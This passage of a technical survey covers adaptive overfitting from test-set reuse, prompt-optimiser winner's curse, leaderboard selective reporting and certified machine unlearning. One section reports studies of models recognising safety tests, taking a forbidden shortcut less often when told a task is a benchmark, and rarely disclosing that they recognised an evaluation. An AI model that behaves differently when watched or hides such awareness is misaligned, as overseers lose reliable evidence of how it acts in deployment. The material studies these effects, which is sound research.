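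All of these limits assume that the test items are drawn independently from one population. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) studies samples whose items are correlated. Under fairly natural conditions, even a randomised mechanism can answer only about n adaptive queries from a sample of n correlated items, so a test set of 10,000 items would support on the order of ten thousand queries instead of a hundred million.

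## Do benchmarks and safety tests need this protection in practice?

In 2019 two teams with several members in common checked Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They found very little adaptive overfitting, the kind caused by reusing a test set. When Dwork and colleagues proposed protecting test sets with privacy noise in 2014, they had cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse does harm, because entrants' scores often dropped on the fresh test set that organisers used at the end. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), similar suspicion fell on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which researchers had used as standard tests for almost a decade.

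### Kaggle and ImageNet

Kaggle randomly splits each competition's test set into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for all the items without knowing which part each belongs to. They see only their public scores until the end, when the private scores decide the winner. Because the split is random, a systematic gap between the two scores suggests adaptive overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

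In 34 of these competitions the score was plain accuracy, and in 33 of them private accuracy rose in step with public accuracy. In most, the average gap between the two was within 2 points in either direction, as chance would produce. Five competitions had larger gaps. One of these had a split that was not really random, and the other four had very little test data. Three of those four had a public or private part of 90, 100 or 209 items, and the fourth had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

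These results are far from the worst case. In a speech recognition competition, entrants made 24,263 submissions against a public part of 3,171 items. With the same number of submissions, the majority attack would score about 99% on 3,171 yes-or-no questions with random answers. In the real competition, the top tenth of submissions did slightly better on the private part than on the public one.

Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of mild overfitting. In a competition on predicting purchases, the public scores of the top submissions were about one point too high. They compared the gap between each submission's public and private scores with the gaps that random splits would produce. In most of the four largest competitions, they found more large gaps than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions. Similar submissions tend to have similar gaps, which explains some of the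 excess, and on a very large test set even a tiny gap is statistically significant. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum size for a test set.

ImageNet's test data had no hidden second half, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They repeated the original procedures, using pictures from the same sources and giving labellers the same instructions. Classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the 10,000 new ImageNet pictures and by 3 to 15 on the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures.

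Sampling error could explain only about one point of this drop. The rest had to come from adaptive overfitting or from a difference between the old and new pictures, and one model's result is not enough to tell which. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, but they generally lost the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their new pictures, so they concluded that the new tests were slightly harder. Tuning could still have inflated all models' scores equally, but the Kaggle results make that less likely, because random splits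 remove the difference in difficulty.

### Why reuse did so little harm

The majority attack relies on independent submissions, but real models are not independent of each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) attributes the lack of overfitting to how similar different models' predictions are. If two models make nearly the same mistakes, the second score adds little information to the first.

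Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) gave another reason in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. The majority attack gains from reversing lists of yes-or-no answers that score badly, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so knowing that an answer is wrong still leaves 999 possibilities. They also observed that the ordinary holdout method was still widely used, from benchmarks to product testing, although mechanisms that add noise or limit feedback were available.

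Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of breaking the textbook rule against tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five small image, signal and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best one using either separate validation data or the test set. Picking on the test set raised the average test score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D, a benchmark of simple synthetic signals. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs it did not raise the score, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. On each benchmark, the same type of model was best under both methods. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of tuning runs.

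Random search doesn't use earlier scores to choose what to try next, so this experiment examines the milder problem of multiple testing. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier scores could inflate results more. They also studied one search at a time, whereas research communities reuse the same benchmark for years.

### When software does the searching

Prompt optimisers write many candidate prompts for a language model, score them on benchmark questions and refine the best ones. They resemble the adaptive analyst of the theory more closely than random search does. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the resulting "winner's curse", in which the highest-scoring candidate has usually also been lucky, so its score is too high.

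Their correction, SIREN, begins when the search is over:

1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates, and take a pool of questions that the search did not use.
2. Split the pool at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half, and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. Measure the weighted average score on the second half.
5. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.

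The test used maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, with 11 open-weight models, four search budgets and two search methods (random search and DSPy, a toolkit for optimising prompts). The table shows how many percentage points each way of reporting was from a common reference score. "Split winner" means picking the single best candidate on one half of the questions, measuring it on the other half, and averaging over ten splits.

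| Questions and search method | Winner's own score | Split winner | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The first column overstates the winner's curse. The reference score uses SIREN's weights, which are nearly equal. If two candidates score 30% and 25%, the better one gets only 51% of the weight. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and the winner may actually be better than that average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps partly reflect different reporting rules. The split winner gives a cleaner comparison, because the chosen candidate is scored on questions that weren't used to choose it. The winner's own score is 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the split winner's. Even this gap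 may slightly overstate the luck, since choosing with only half the questions is less likely to find the best candidate.

An error of this size matters when the benefit of tuning is small. The model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on the maths questions with its default prompt. After a medium-sized DSPy search, the reference score was 19.3%, but the winner's own score was 21.4%, which made tuning look worthwhile. The winner's score matched the reference on whether tuning helped in 109 of the 176 combinations, and SIREN matched it in 167. This comparison also favours SIREN, because SIREN and the reference share weights.

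The search software had not used the evaluation questions before, so the experiment measures the effect of choosing once from a finished shortlist. It does not measure the effect of reusing the same questions over many rounds, which is where the theory predicts problems.

SIREN corrects a score after the search, while a differentially private mechanism limits what the searcher can learn during it. SIREN needs a frozen shortlist and a pool of fresh questions, and its confidence intervals are approximations that improve as the pool grows. If someone uses its results to guide another search, those questions are no longer fresh. A private mechanism can protect the same questions through many rounds, but it adds noise to its answers.

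Both methods rely on choices that change little when one question changes. If someone drew a single candidate at random according to SIREN's weights, the draw would be differentially private with ε = 2/m, because replacing one of the m scoring questions moves each candidate's score by at most 1/m. SIREN as a whole is not private, because it publishes exact averages. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, the gradual weights also improved SIREN's confidence intervals, which contained the true value 93.7% to 96.0% of the time, compared with 89.8% when picking a single winner.

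### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to compare two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that the Arena let a few providers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period they studied. In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of its comparisons. Singh and colleagues then submitted several versions to the real Arena and confirmed that a provider can gain this way even if the versions are identical.

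Privacy noise would make selective publication worse. The best of ten equally good versions scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level, and adding noise to each score increases the standard deviation. A disclosure rule would work better. The organiser could publish every version's score, or collect new votes for the chosen version and count only those.

Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena showed visitors closed commercial models more often than open ones and removed fewer of the closed models. The providers of closed models therefore received more data on what visitors ask and prefer, and could use it to fit their models to the Arena. Adding noise to the scores would not prevent this either, since the providers learn from the conversations.

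### Failures that noise cannot repair

The transfer theorem assumes that developers learn about the test items only through the mechanism's answers. Contamination, where test items end up in a model's training data, violates this assumption and can inflate scores far more than tuning on the test set. When Fregonara and colleagues deliberately trained models on the test items, every type of model scored between 98.9% and 100%. On MNIST-1D, their best properly trained model scored about 65%, and choosing its settings on the test set added one point. Training with DP-SGD could limit what a model memorises from one copy of a test item, but by group privacy the guarantee weakens with each additional copy.

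The theorem also guarantees a score's accuracy only for the population from which the test items came, which may differ from real use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that hand-written safety prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six did worse in the evaluations.

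Hsu and Arnesen suspect that the models' guesses about a test's purpose explain part of this gap. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that fits this finding, using a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The line reveals both that the task is a test and what it measures. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work.

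Models often recognise tests without such a hint, and they may not mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has also looked for signs of test awareness in its models' internal activity. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found that such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening.

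Differential privacy does not stop models from recognising tests, because its noise hides only the influence of single scenarios, and a model can recognise a test from features that all its scenarios share. Developers can instead compare test results with the model's behaviour elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment and adversarial audits.

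### A safety test with 200 scenarios

Suppose a developer has 200 scenarios and measures the share in which a model misbehaves. The team changes the model after every score and wants to test about 20 versions. If the test adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each score, the noise it needs follows from the same swap argument as the transfer theorem:

1. Replacing one scenario changes a score by at most 1/200, or half a point.
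2. After k scores, the two possible distributions of everything the team has seen are no easier to tell apart than two bell curves whose centres lie μ = √k/(200s) standard deviations apart. This holds even if each version depends on the earlier scores.
3. The test result of the next version therefore differs from its true value by at most 2Φ(μ/2) − 1 on average, before its own noise. This is about 0.4μ when μ is small.
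4. To keep this error within 5 points, μ must be at most about 0.125, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.44 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The noise must then be at least 4√k points.

For 20 scores, the noise on each has a standard deviation of about 18 points. The team can get at most six scores if it needs to keep the standard deviation to 10 points, and only one if it needs to keep it to 5.

This much noise would make the scores unusable. For a model that misbehaves in 10% of scenarios, random sampling of 200 scenarios gives a standard deviation of only 2.1 points, and the noise would be more than eight times that. It would also exceed the roughly 10 points that the majority attack gains from 20 exact scores on 200 coin-flip questions. Releasing 20 scores with noise and average error both limited to 2 points would take about 4,500 scenarios. A guarantee that covers every score with 95% confidence would take many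 more.

The team can do much better with a strict pass-or-fail rule and no noise. Suppose a version passes only if it never misbehaves in the 200 scenarios, the team learns only the verdict, and testing stops at the first pass. Every verdict before that is "fail", so the team could have planned the whole sequence of versions in advance. The only remaining problem is multiple testing, because each extra version is another chance for a bad one to pass. A version that misbehaves 3% of the time has a 0.23% chance of passing (0.97²⁰⁰). If the team tries 20 versions, the chance that any version with a misbehaviour rate of 3% or more passes is below 5%. At the same confidence, a test of a single version could rule out rates above 1.5%, so allowing up to 20 versions only doubles this threshold.

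The calculation requires independent scenarios. The team may learn little more from two hundred rewordings of ten situations than from ten scenarios. The 4,000 Kaggle recordings had a similar limitation because they came from only seven people. The team also must not read the transcripts of failed scenarios, because these reveal far more than a verdict. Developers need such transcripts to find out what went wrong, so they would have to keep a separate set of scenarios for that.

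## What does it mean to certify that a model has forgotten data?

Deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence on models already trained on it. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people withdraw their data, and developers sometimes discover that they trained on poisoned or copyrighted examples. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete models derived from the data of users who had closed their accounts, as Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues note in *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021).

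A developer can retrain without the unwanted records (the forget set), but for a large model this can take weeks and cost millions. Machine unlearning methods alter the existing model instead. Certified unlearning adds a proof that the altered model is nearly indistinguishable, in the differential privacy sense, from one produced without the forget set.

### Two reference points

Suppose an algorithm $A$ trains a model on a dataset $S$, and someone then asks to remove a forget set $U$ of at most m records. The remaining records form the retain set $R$. An unlearning algorithm $\bar A$ takes the forget set, the trained model and possibly some stored statistics $T(S)$, and returns a new model. The pair is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every $S$, every such $U$ and every set $W$ of possible models,

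$$\Pr[\bar A(U,A(S),T(S))\in W]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{reference model}\in W]+\delta ,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged.

Researchers use two different reference models. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses $A(R)$, the result of full retraining on the retain set. Sekhari and colleagues use $\bar A(\emptyset,A(R),T(R))$, the result of training on the retain set and then running the unlearning algorithm with an empty request.

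The choice of reference determines where the noise goes. If the reference is full retraining and training is deterministic, retraining always produces the same model, and the unlearned model has to match it exactly (except with probability δ). An approximate method therefore has to add noise during the original training, which lowers accuracy even if nobody ever requests a deletion. With the reference of Sekhari and colleagues, the original model can be free of noise, because the unlearning algorithm adds noise on both sides of the comparison.

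The definition used by Sekhari and colleagues also admits useless algorithms. An unlearning algorithm that always returns the same untrained model satisfies it with ε = 0, because the output is the same on both sides of the comparison, but it would fail a comparison with full retraining. The definition therefore needs a separate accuracy requirement. Sekhari and colleagues require good performance only from the model released after a deletion request. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) argue in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* that the best algorithm under this rule goes against the spirit of unlearning, and they propose a stricter requirement.

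Both definitions protect against an observer who may know the entire retain set. In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) consider this assumption unrealistic and propose a weaker definition, in which an attacker can obtain at most what the system has stored, so a system that stores less data has less to protect.

Under either reference, an unlearned model can have parameters close to the reference model's and still reveal that it was trained on the deleted data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each weight depends on a single training record and stays at exactly zero if that record is absent. If an unlearning method shrinks one of these weights almost to zero, the model is very close to the retrained one, but the nonzero weight still shows that the record was used. Approximate methods add noise to hide such traces.

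### How the definition differs from differential privacy

Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, and the developer does not know in advance which record an observer will ask about. In unlearning, the developer knows the forget set and can use it. For each request, the guarantee only has to hold between the unlearned model and the reference model for the same retain set. It allows models with different retain sets to differ completely.

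A nearest-neighbour classifier allows exact removal of training data but provides no differential privacy. It stores its training examples and gives each new item the label of the most similar one. If a developer deletes an example from the list, the result is exactly the classifier that retraining without it would give, so ε = 0 for removal.

Conversely, a model trained with differential privacy already satisfies the unlearning definition. Removing one record from $S$ gives a neighbouring dataset $R$, so the model trained on $S$ is nearly indistinguishable from one trained on $R$. The developer can therefore answer a deletion request without changing the model. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, also point out that because the developer never publishes a second model, nobody can compare two versions to work out what changed.

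The disadvantage is lost accuracy. By group privacy, a guarantee of ε = 1 for 100 deletions requires training with ε = 0.01 for each record. Guo and colleagues trained a differentially private classifier to recognise house numbers in images, aiming to support ten deletions at a total ε of about 0.1. Its accuracy was only 22.7%. They then used a private network only to extract features, and trained a final linear layer from which they could remove records by the method described next. This raised the accuracy to 71.2% at about the same ε.

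### Removing a record with one Newton step

The method of Guo and colleagues applies to linear models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, and a penalty on large weights ensures that it has a single lowest point. For n records with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the developer minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w\cdot x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+b\cdot w ,$$

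where $w$ is the list of weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and $b$ is a random vector that supplies the noise.

1. Draw each coordinate of $b$ from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and train the model to the minimum $w^*$.
2. When someone asks to remove a record $(x,y)$, compute its contribution to the gradient at the minimum, $\Delta=\lambda w^*+\nabla\ell(w^*\cdot x,\,y)$.
3. Compute the Hessian $H$ of the loss on the remaining records. This matrix of second derivatives describes how the loss curves around $w^*$.
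4. Calculate the new weights $w^-=w^*+H^{-1}\Delta$.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the length of the gradient that remains at $w^-$, and add it to a running total. If the total exceeds $\sigma\varepsilon/c$, where $c=\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$, retrain from scratch with a new $b$. Otherwise, use the new weights.

The gradient of the full loss is zero at $w^*$, so removing the record leaves a gradient of −Δ. Step 4 takes one Newton step to where the minimum would be if the curvature were constant. In least-squares regression the curvature is constant, so the step is exact and needs no noise. In logistic regression the curvature varies, so a small gradient $u$ remains, and its direction could reveal something about the deleted record.

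The random vector hides this remainder. The new weights are exactly the minimum for $b-u$, and only approximately the minimum for the $b$ that the developer drew. If $u$ is short compared with σ, the developer would have been nearly as likely to draw $b-u$ as $b$ when retraining.

For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, the worst-case bound on the remaining gradient is $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$, which is 0.1 with 100,001 records and λ = 0.01. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, c is about 4.39, so one removal requires σ ≈ 0.44. If the developer had left the model unchanged, the remaining gradient could have had a length of about 2, and hiding it would have required σ ≈ 8.8. The Newton step therefore reduces the noise by a factor of 20, and this factor grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

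The bounds add up over successive removals, so 100 removals one at a time require σ ≈ 44. Removing all 100 in a single step requires σ ≈ 4,400, because the bound for a batch grows with the square of its size. Setting the penalty λ to 0.001 raises the bound for a single removal to 10, which is worse than the bound for leaving the model alone.

In practice the remaining gradient is much smaller than this. Guo and colleagues also derived a bound from the actual data, which they use in step 5. In their experiments, it was several orders of magnitude lower. They tested the method on a million photographs of scenes, using features from a network trained on public images. At ε = 1, the model supported more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. A removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. In a test with handwritten digits,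 oddly shaped ones were the hardest to remove because they had changed the model the most.

The method inverts a matrix with one row and one column for every weight, which is impractical for large models. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so they require other methods.

### How many records can a model forget?

Sekhari and colleagues define deletion capacity as the largest number of records a developer can remove while keeping the model's expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible, even if an adversary chooses which ones.

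Exact unlearning does not guarantee a large capacity. Suppose a model estimates the average of 1,000 coin flips, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, with squared error as its loss. A developer can remove any flip exactly by subtracting it from the total and dividing by the new count. But if 167 of about 500 people who flipped heads withdraw their data, the average falls from 0.5 to just below 0.4, and the loss exceeds the limit of 0.01. Sekhari and colleagues proved that for some problems the capacity is at most a fixed fraction of the data, even if the algorithm can access every retained record.

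Their own algorithm resembles that of Guo and colleagues, but it trains without noise and stores the Hessian of the full dataset. When a request arrives, it subtracts the forget set's contribution from the Hessian, takes a Newton step and then adds Gaussian noise. If L limits the length of each record's gradient and M limits how fast the curvature changes, the distance from the retrained model is at most

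$$\frac{2ML^2m^2}{\lambda^3n^2}.$$

This error is proportional to (m/n)². Without a Newton step, removing m records can move the minimum by a distance proportional to m/n, and differential privacy has to hide all of it. In both cases, noise across d parameters has a total length about √d times the noise on each one. The loss of accuracy therefore grows as √d·m²/n² with the Newton step and as √d·m/n with differential privacy. Keeping it below a fixed limit gives these capacities, ignoring constants and logarithms:

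| Method | Deletion capacity | With a million records and 10,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | n/√d | 10,000 |
| Newton step with a stored Hessian | n/d^¼ | 100,000 |

The constants can be large, since the error bound contains 1/λ³. The stored Hessian has d² entries, which is 100 million in this example and would be 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion parameters.

The improvement depends on stored information. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, proved that, for some convex losses, no algorithm that keeps only the trained model can do better than about n/√d. Differential privacy is therefore the best available approach in that setting. It also avoids the security risk that stored statistics about the training data could leak.

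The trained model and the forget set may not contain enough information to work out what the model would have been without the deleted data. Suppose the "model" is the median of a list of numbers. The lists 1, 5, 6 and 1, 5, 9 both have a median of 5. If someone withdraws the 1, the correct median is 5.5 for the first list and 7 for the second, and an algorithm that sees only the 5 and the 1 cannot tell which is correct. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves limits of this kind for several standard learning algorithms. It concludes that a model designed for deletion without access to the rest of its training data may have to retain more information about that data than an ordinary model does.

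*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) later presented an algorithm based on gradient descent. Its capacity does not shrink as the number of parameters grows, provided the forget set comes from the same distribution as the other data.

### Requests that depend on the published model

People may ask for deletion because of what a published model reveals about them. For example, security researchers might demonstrate an attack that identifies a certain group of people in the training data, and many of them might then withdraw their data. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes another case, in which a model reproduces someone's personal information only after the developer has processed other people's requests. That person can object only if the developer still accepts requests after publishing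 the new model.

Many unlearning proofs assume that the forget set, the data to be removed, is independent of the random choices made during training. But the published model depends on those choices, so deletion requests made in response to the model can depend on them too. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that some proofs fail for such requests. The problem resembles the reuse of a test set, where later questions depend on earlier answers.

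Their main example is SISA, a method that randomly divides the training data into parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. The models then vote on every answer. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. If deletion requests do not depend on the published models, the resulting models have exactly the same distribution as models produced by full retraining.

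Suppose every record appears twice in the data, and the developer randomly divides the data into three shards. Each model memorises its own shard and gives a dummy answer to everything else. The models' majority vote is right about a record when its two copies are in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. Everyone whose record the system gets right then asks for deletion. The remaining records all have both copies in the same shard, so only one of the three models has memorised the answer and the vote is always wrong. Full retraining would divide the remaining data afresh and get about two-thirds right again, so an observer can easily tell SISA's result from that of full retraining.

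Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA on three standard image datasets. They guessed each training image's shard by checking which model was most confident of the correct label, then deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards. The models for those shards became detectably worse than the others, which would not happen on average after full retraining.

Applying differential privacy to the random choices instead of the training data repairs the guarantee. In this version of SISA, the protected record is the randomness used for one shard, and the system adds noise to the vote before publishing an answer. Deletion requests then reveal little about how the developer divided the data. The proof uses max-information, the same quantity that limits overfitting to a reused test set. Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, and the developer has to retrain everything when the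 budget runs out.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their theorem make it useless in most realistic settings. But in their experiments, modest noise during training stopped the attack on all three datasets, with only a small loss of accuracy.

Algorithms that draw their noise after the request arrives do not have this problem, so the guarantee of Sekhari and colleagues still holds. Gupta and colleagues also list the Newton method of Guo and colleagues as safe. But that method draws its noise $b$ during training, before any request, so it does not meet Gupta and colleagues' own criterion.

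Even full retraining may not protect a deleted record when deletion requests depend on the model. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, give an example in which the model outputs the sum of its records, which are either −2, −1 and 2 or −2, 1 and 2. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number withdraws; otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. In the first case the sum is −1, so only the 2 remains. In the second it is 1, so only the −2 remains. Someone who knows how people react, but sees only the final sum, can tell whether the deleted records included −1 or 1, even though the developer deleted them all correctly.

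Chourasia and Shah therefore argue that similarity to retraining is the wrong goal. They require the new model to be nearly indistinguishable from something that never depended on the deleted record, even indirectly through other people's reactions. They prove that this also requires privacy for the remaining records, and that noisy gradient descent can provide it. They also forbid hidden intermediate results, because an algorithm that keeps them could satisfy the usual definition at each release while leaking a deleted record over many releases.

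### Is the noise larger than necessary?

Many unlearning algorithms set their noise by worst-case sensitivity, as differential privacy does. Heinzler and colleagues argue that this is often far too much. The unlearned model and the reference model have the same retain set, so the noise only has to hide how much the forget set could have changed the result for that particular retain set. They call this quantity retain sensitivity:

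$$\mathrm{RS}^{(m)}(R)=\max_{|Z|\le m}\lVert f(R\cup Z)-f(R)\rVert ,$$

where $f$ is the calculation before noise and $Z$ is any set of up to m extra records.

If incomes range from 0 to 1,000,000, the worst possible dataset for computing a median is one where half the people earn nothing and the other half earn a million. Two extra records can then move the median by 1,000,000, and differential privacy has to allow for that change. But if the people on either side of the median in the retain set earn within 10 of it, two extra records can move the median by at most 10, so unlearning needs only 1/100,000 as much noise.

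Differential privacy cannot use this shortcut, because the amount of noise would depend on the dataset and could itself reveal a record. In unlearning, the amount of noise depends on the same retain set on both sides of the comparison, so it reveals nothing about what the developer deleted.

For models with a convex loss, the reduction in noise depends on curvature. The usual analysis relies only on the curvature λ that the penalty guarantees, but the retained data often give the loss a larger minimum curvature, $\lambda_R$. In the Newton method, using $\lambda_R$ reduces the bound on the noise by a factor of $(\lambda_R/\lambda)^3$, which is 1,000 if λ is 0.001 and $\lambda_R$ is 0.01. Developers often choose a small λ because it gives the most accurate model. In tests on handwritten digits with a small λ, Heinzler and colleagues found that the usual noise made the classifier nearly random,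 while theirs left it nearly as accurate as a fully retrained one.

The same argument improves the unlearning guarantee for some models that are already private. Suppose the developer added Gaussian noise to a trained model to achieve ε = 1 for each record, and the retain sensitivity is a tenth of the worst-case value. The guarantee for deleting ten records is then ε = 1 instead of ε = 10, without any change to the model.

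The proof assumes that the unlearning algorithm has the whole retain set, which a developer may not want to keep. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to calculate the retain sensitivity with little enough computation to make unlearning worthwhile. They also note that, with less noise, the guarantee need not protect the people who stay in the dataset. Chourasia and Shah proved that if deletion requests depend on the published model, protecting deleted records requires protecting the remaining ones, so the smaller amount of noise may not be enough to keep a deleted record secret even though it is enough to imitate retraining.

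### Why the weights cannot prove forgetting

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can establish from a model's weights whether it has forgotten a record. Training on different datasets can produce the same weights, so a model that learned from the record could also have arisen without it. If the test were closeness to some model retrained without the record, a developer could leave the original model unchanged and claim to have unlearned the record.

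A training log does not settle the matter either. Such a log lists the intermediate versions of a model and the batch of examples used at each step, so that an auditor can repeat the steps and compare the results. Thudi and colleagues show how a dishonest developer could forge one:

1. Find every step in the original log that used the record.
2. Search the other training data for a batch that would have produced almost the same average gradient at that step.
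3. Put the new batch in the log in place of the old one, and leave all the weights as they were.

Each step still passes the auditor's check, which has a small tolerance for differences between computers. The developer now has a log of training without the record, but never retrained the model. Thudi and colleagues proved that such substitutes exist for the usual way of training neural networks, under assumptions they consider realistic, and found them for standard models and datasets.

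The argument by Thudi and colleagues rules out any definition based only on the final weights. Certified unlearning compares the probabilities of all possible outputs under two specified procedures, so it remains meaningful even when both procedures can produce the same model. But the certificate applies to the algorithm, and a single set of weights does not show which algorithm produced it. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that an auditor has to verify that the developer ran the certified algorithm. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a computer produces a proof that it ran a particular program correctly.

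## Can unlearning be certified for neural networks?

The certificates for linear models depend on a bowl-shaped loss, where weights with a nearly zero gradient must lie close to the single lowest point. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) uses this fact to let an auditor check unlearning by confirming only that the gradient is small and that the developer added noise. A neural network's loss, however, has many low points, and a single record can determine which one training reaches.

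Suppose a model has one weight w and the loss (w² − 1)²/4 − bw, where b depends on the data. Training starts at w = 0. If b = 0.001, the weight ends up near +1. If deleting a record changes b to −0.001, retraining leads to a weight near −1. A Newton step from the original model gives a weight of about 0.9995. The new gradient there is almost zero, but the retrained weight is still about 2 away. The noise would have to hide that distance, however small the change in b.

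Output perturbation is a simple method that needs no assumption about the loss. The developer shrinks the weights until their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most C₀, then adds Gaussian noise once. Any two such models are at most 2C₀ apart, so for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the noise on each weight needs a standard deviation of 9.7C₀. In a model with 20,000 weights, the noise vector is then over a thousand times longer than the weight vector. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, still calls non-convexity a key barrier to certifying deep networks.

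### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, spread the noise over several training steps on the retain set:

1. Shrink the weights x to length C₀ if they are longer.
2. Compute a gradient g on a batch of retained data, and clip it to length C₁.
3. Replace x with x − γ(g + λx) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every weight. Here γ is the learning rate, and λ sets the strength of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.
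4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T noisy updates, then fine-tune on the retain set without clipping or noise.

The proof uses a second, hypothetical run of the same procedure that starts from a model trained without the forget set. The two starting models are at most 2C₀ apart. In each update, weight decay multiplies the gap by 1 − γλ, and the gradients can widen it by at most 2γC₁ because clipping limits their length regardless of the loss function.

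The noise then hides part of the gap. Hiding a distance a costs a privacy loss proportional to a²/σ², and these losses add up over the updates. Hiding a distance of 1 all at once therefore costs 1 unit, while hiding it in 100 pieces of 0.01 costs only 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 units. Once the noise has covered the whole gap, the two final models are nearly indistinguishable. Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards can't undo this, since it uses only retained data. Without weight decay, the noise needed is

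$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(C_0+C_1\gamma T)^2 ,$$

and with weight decay it is

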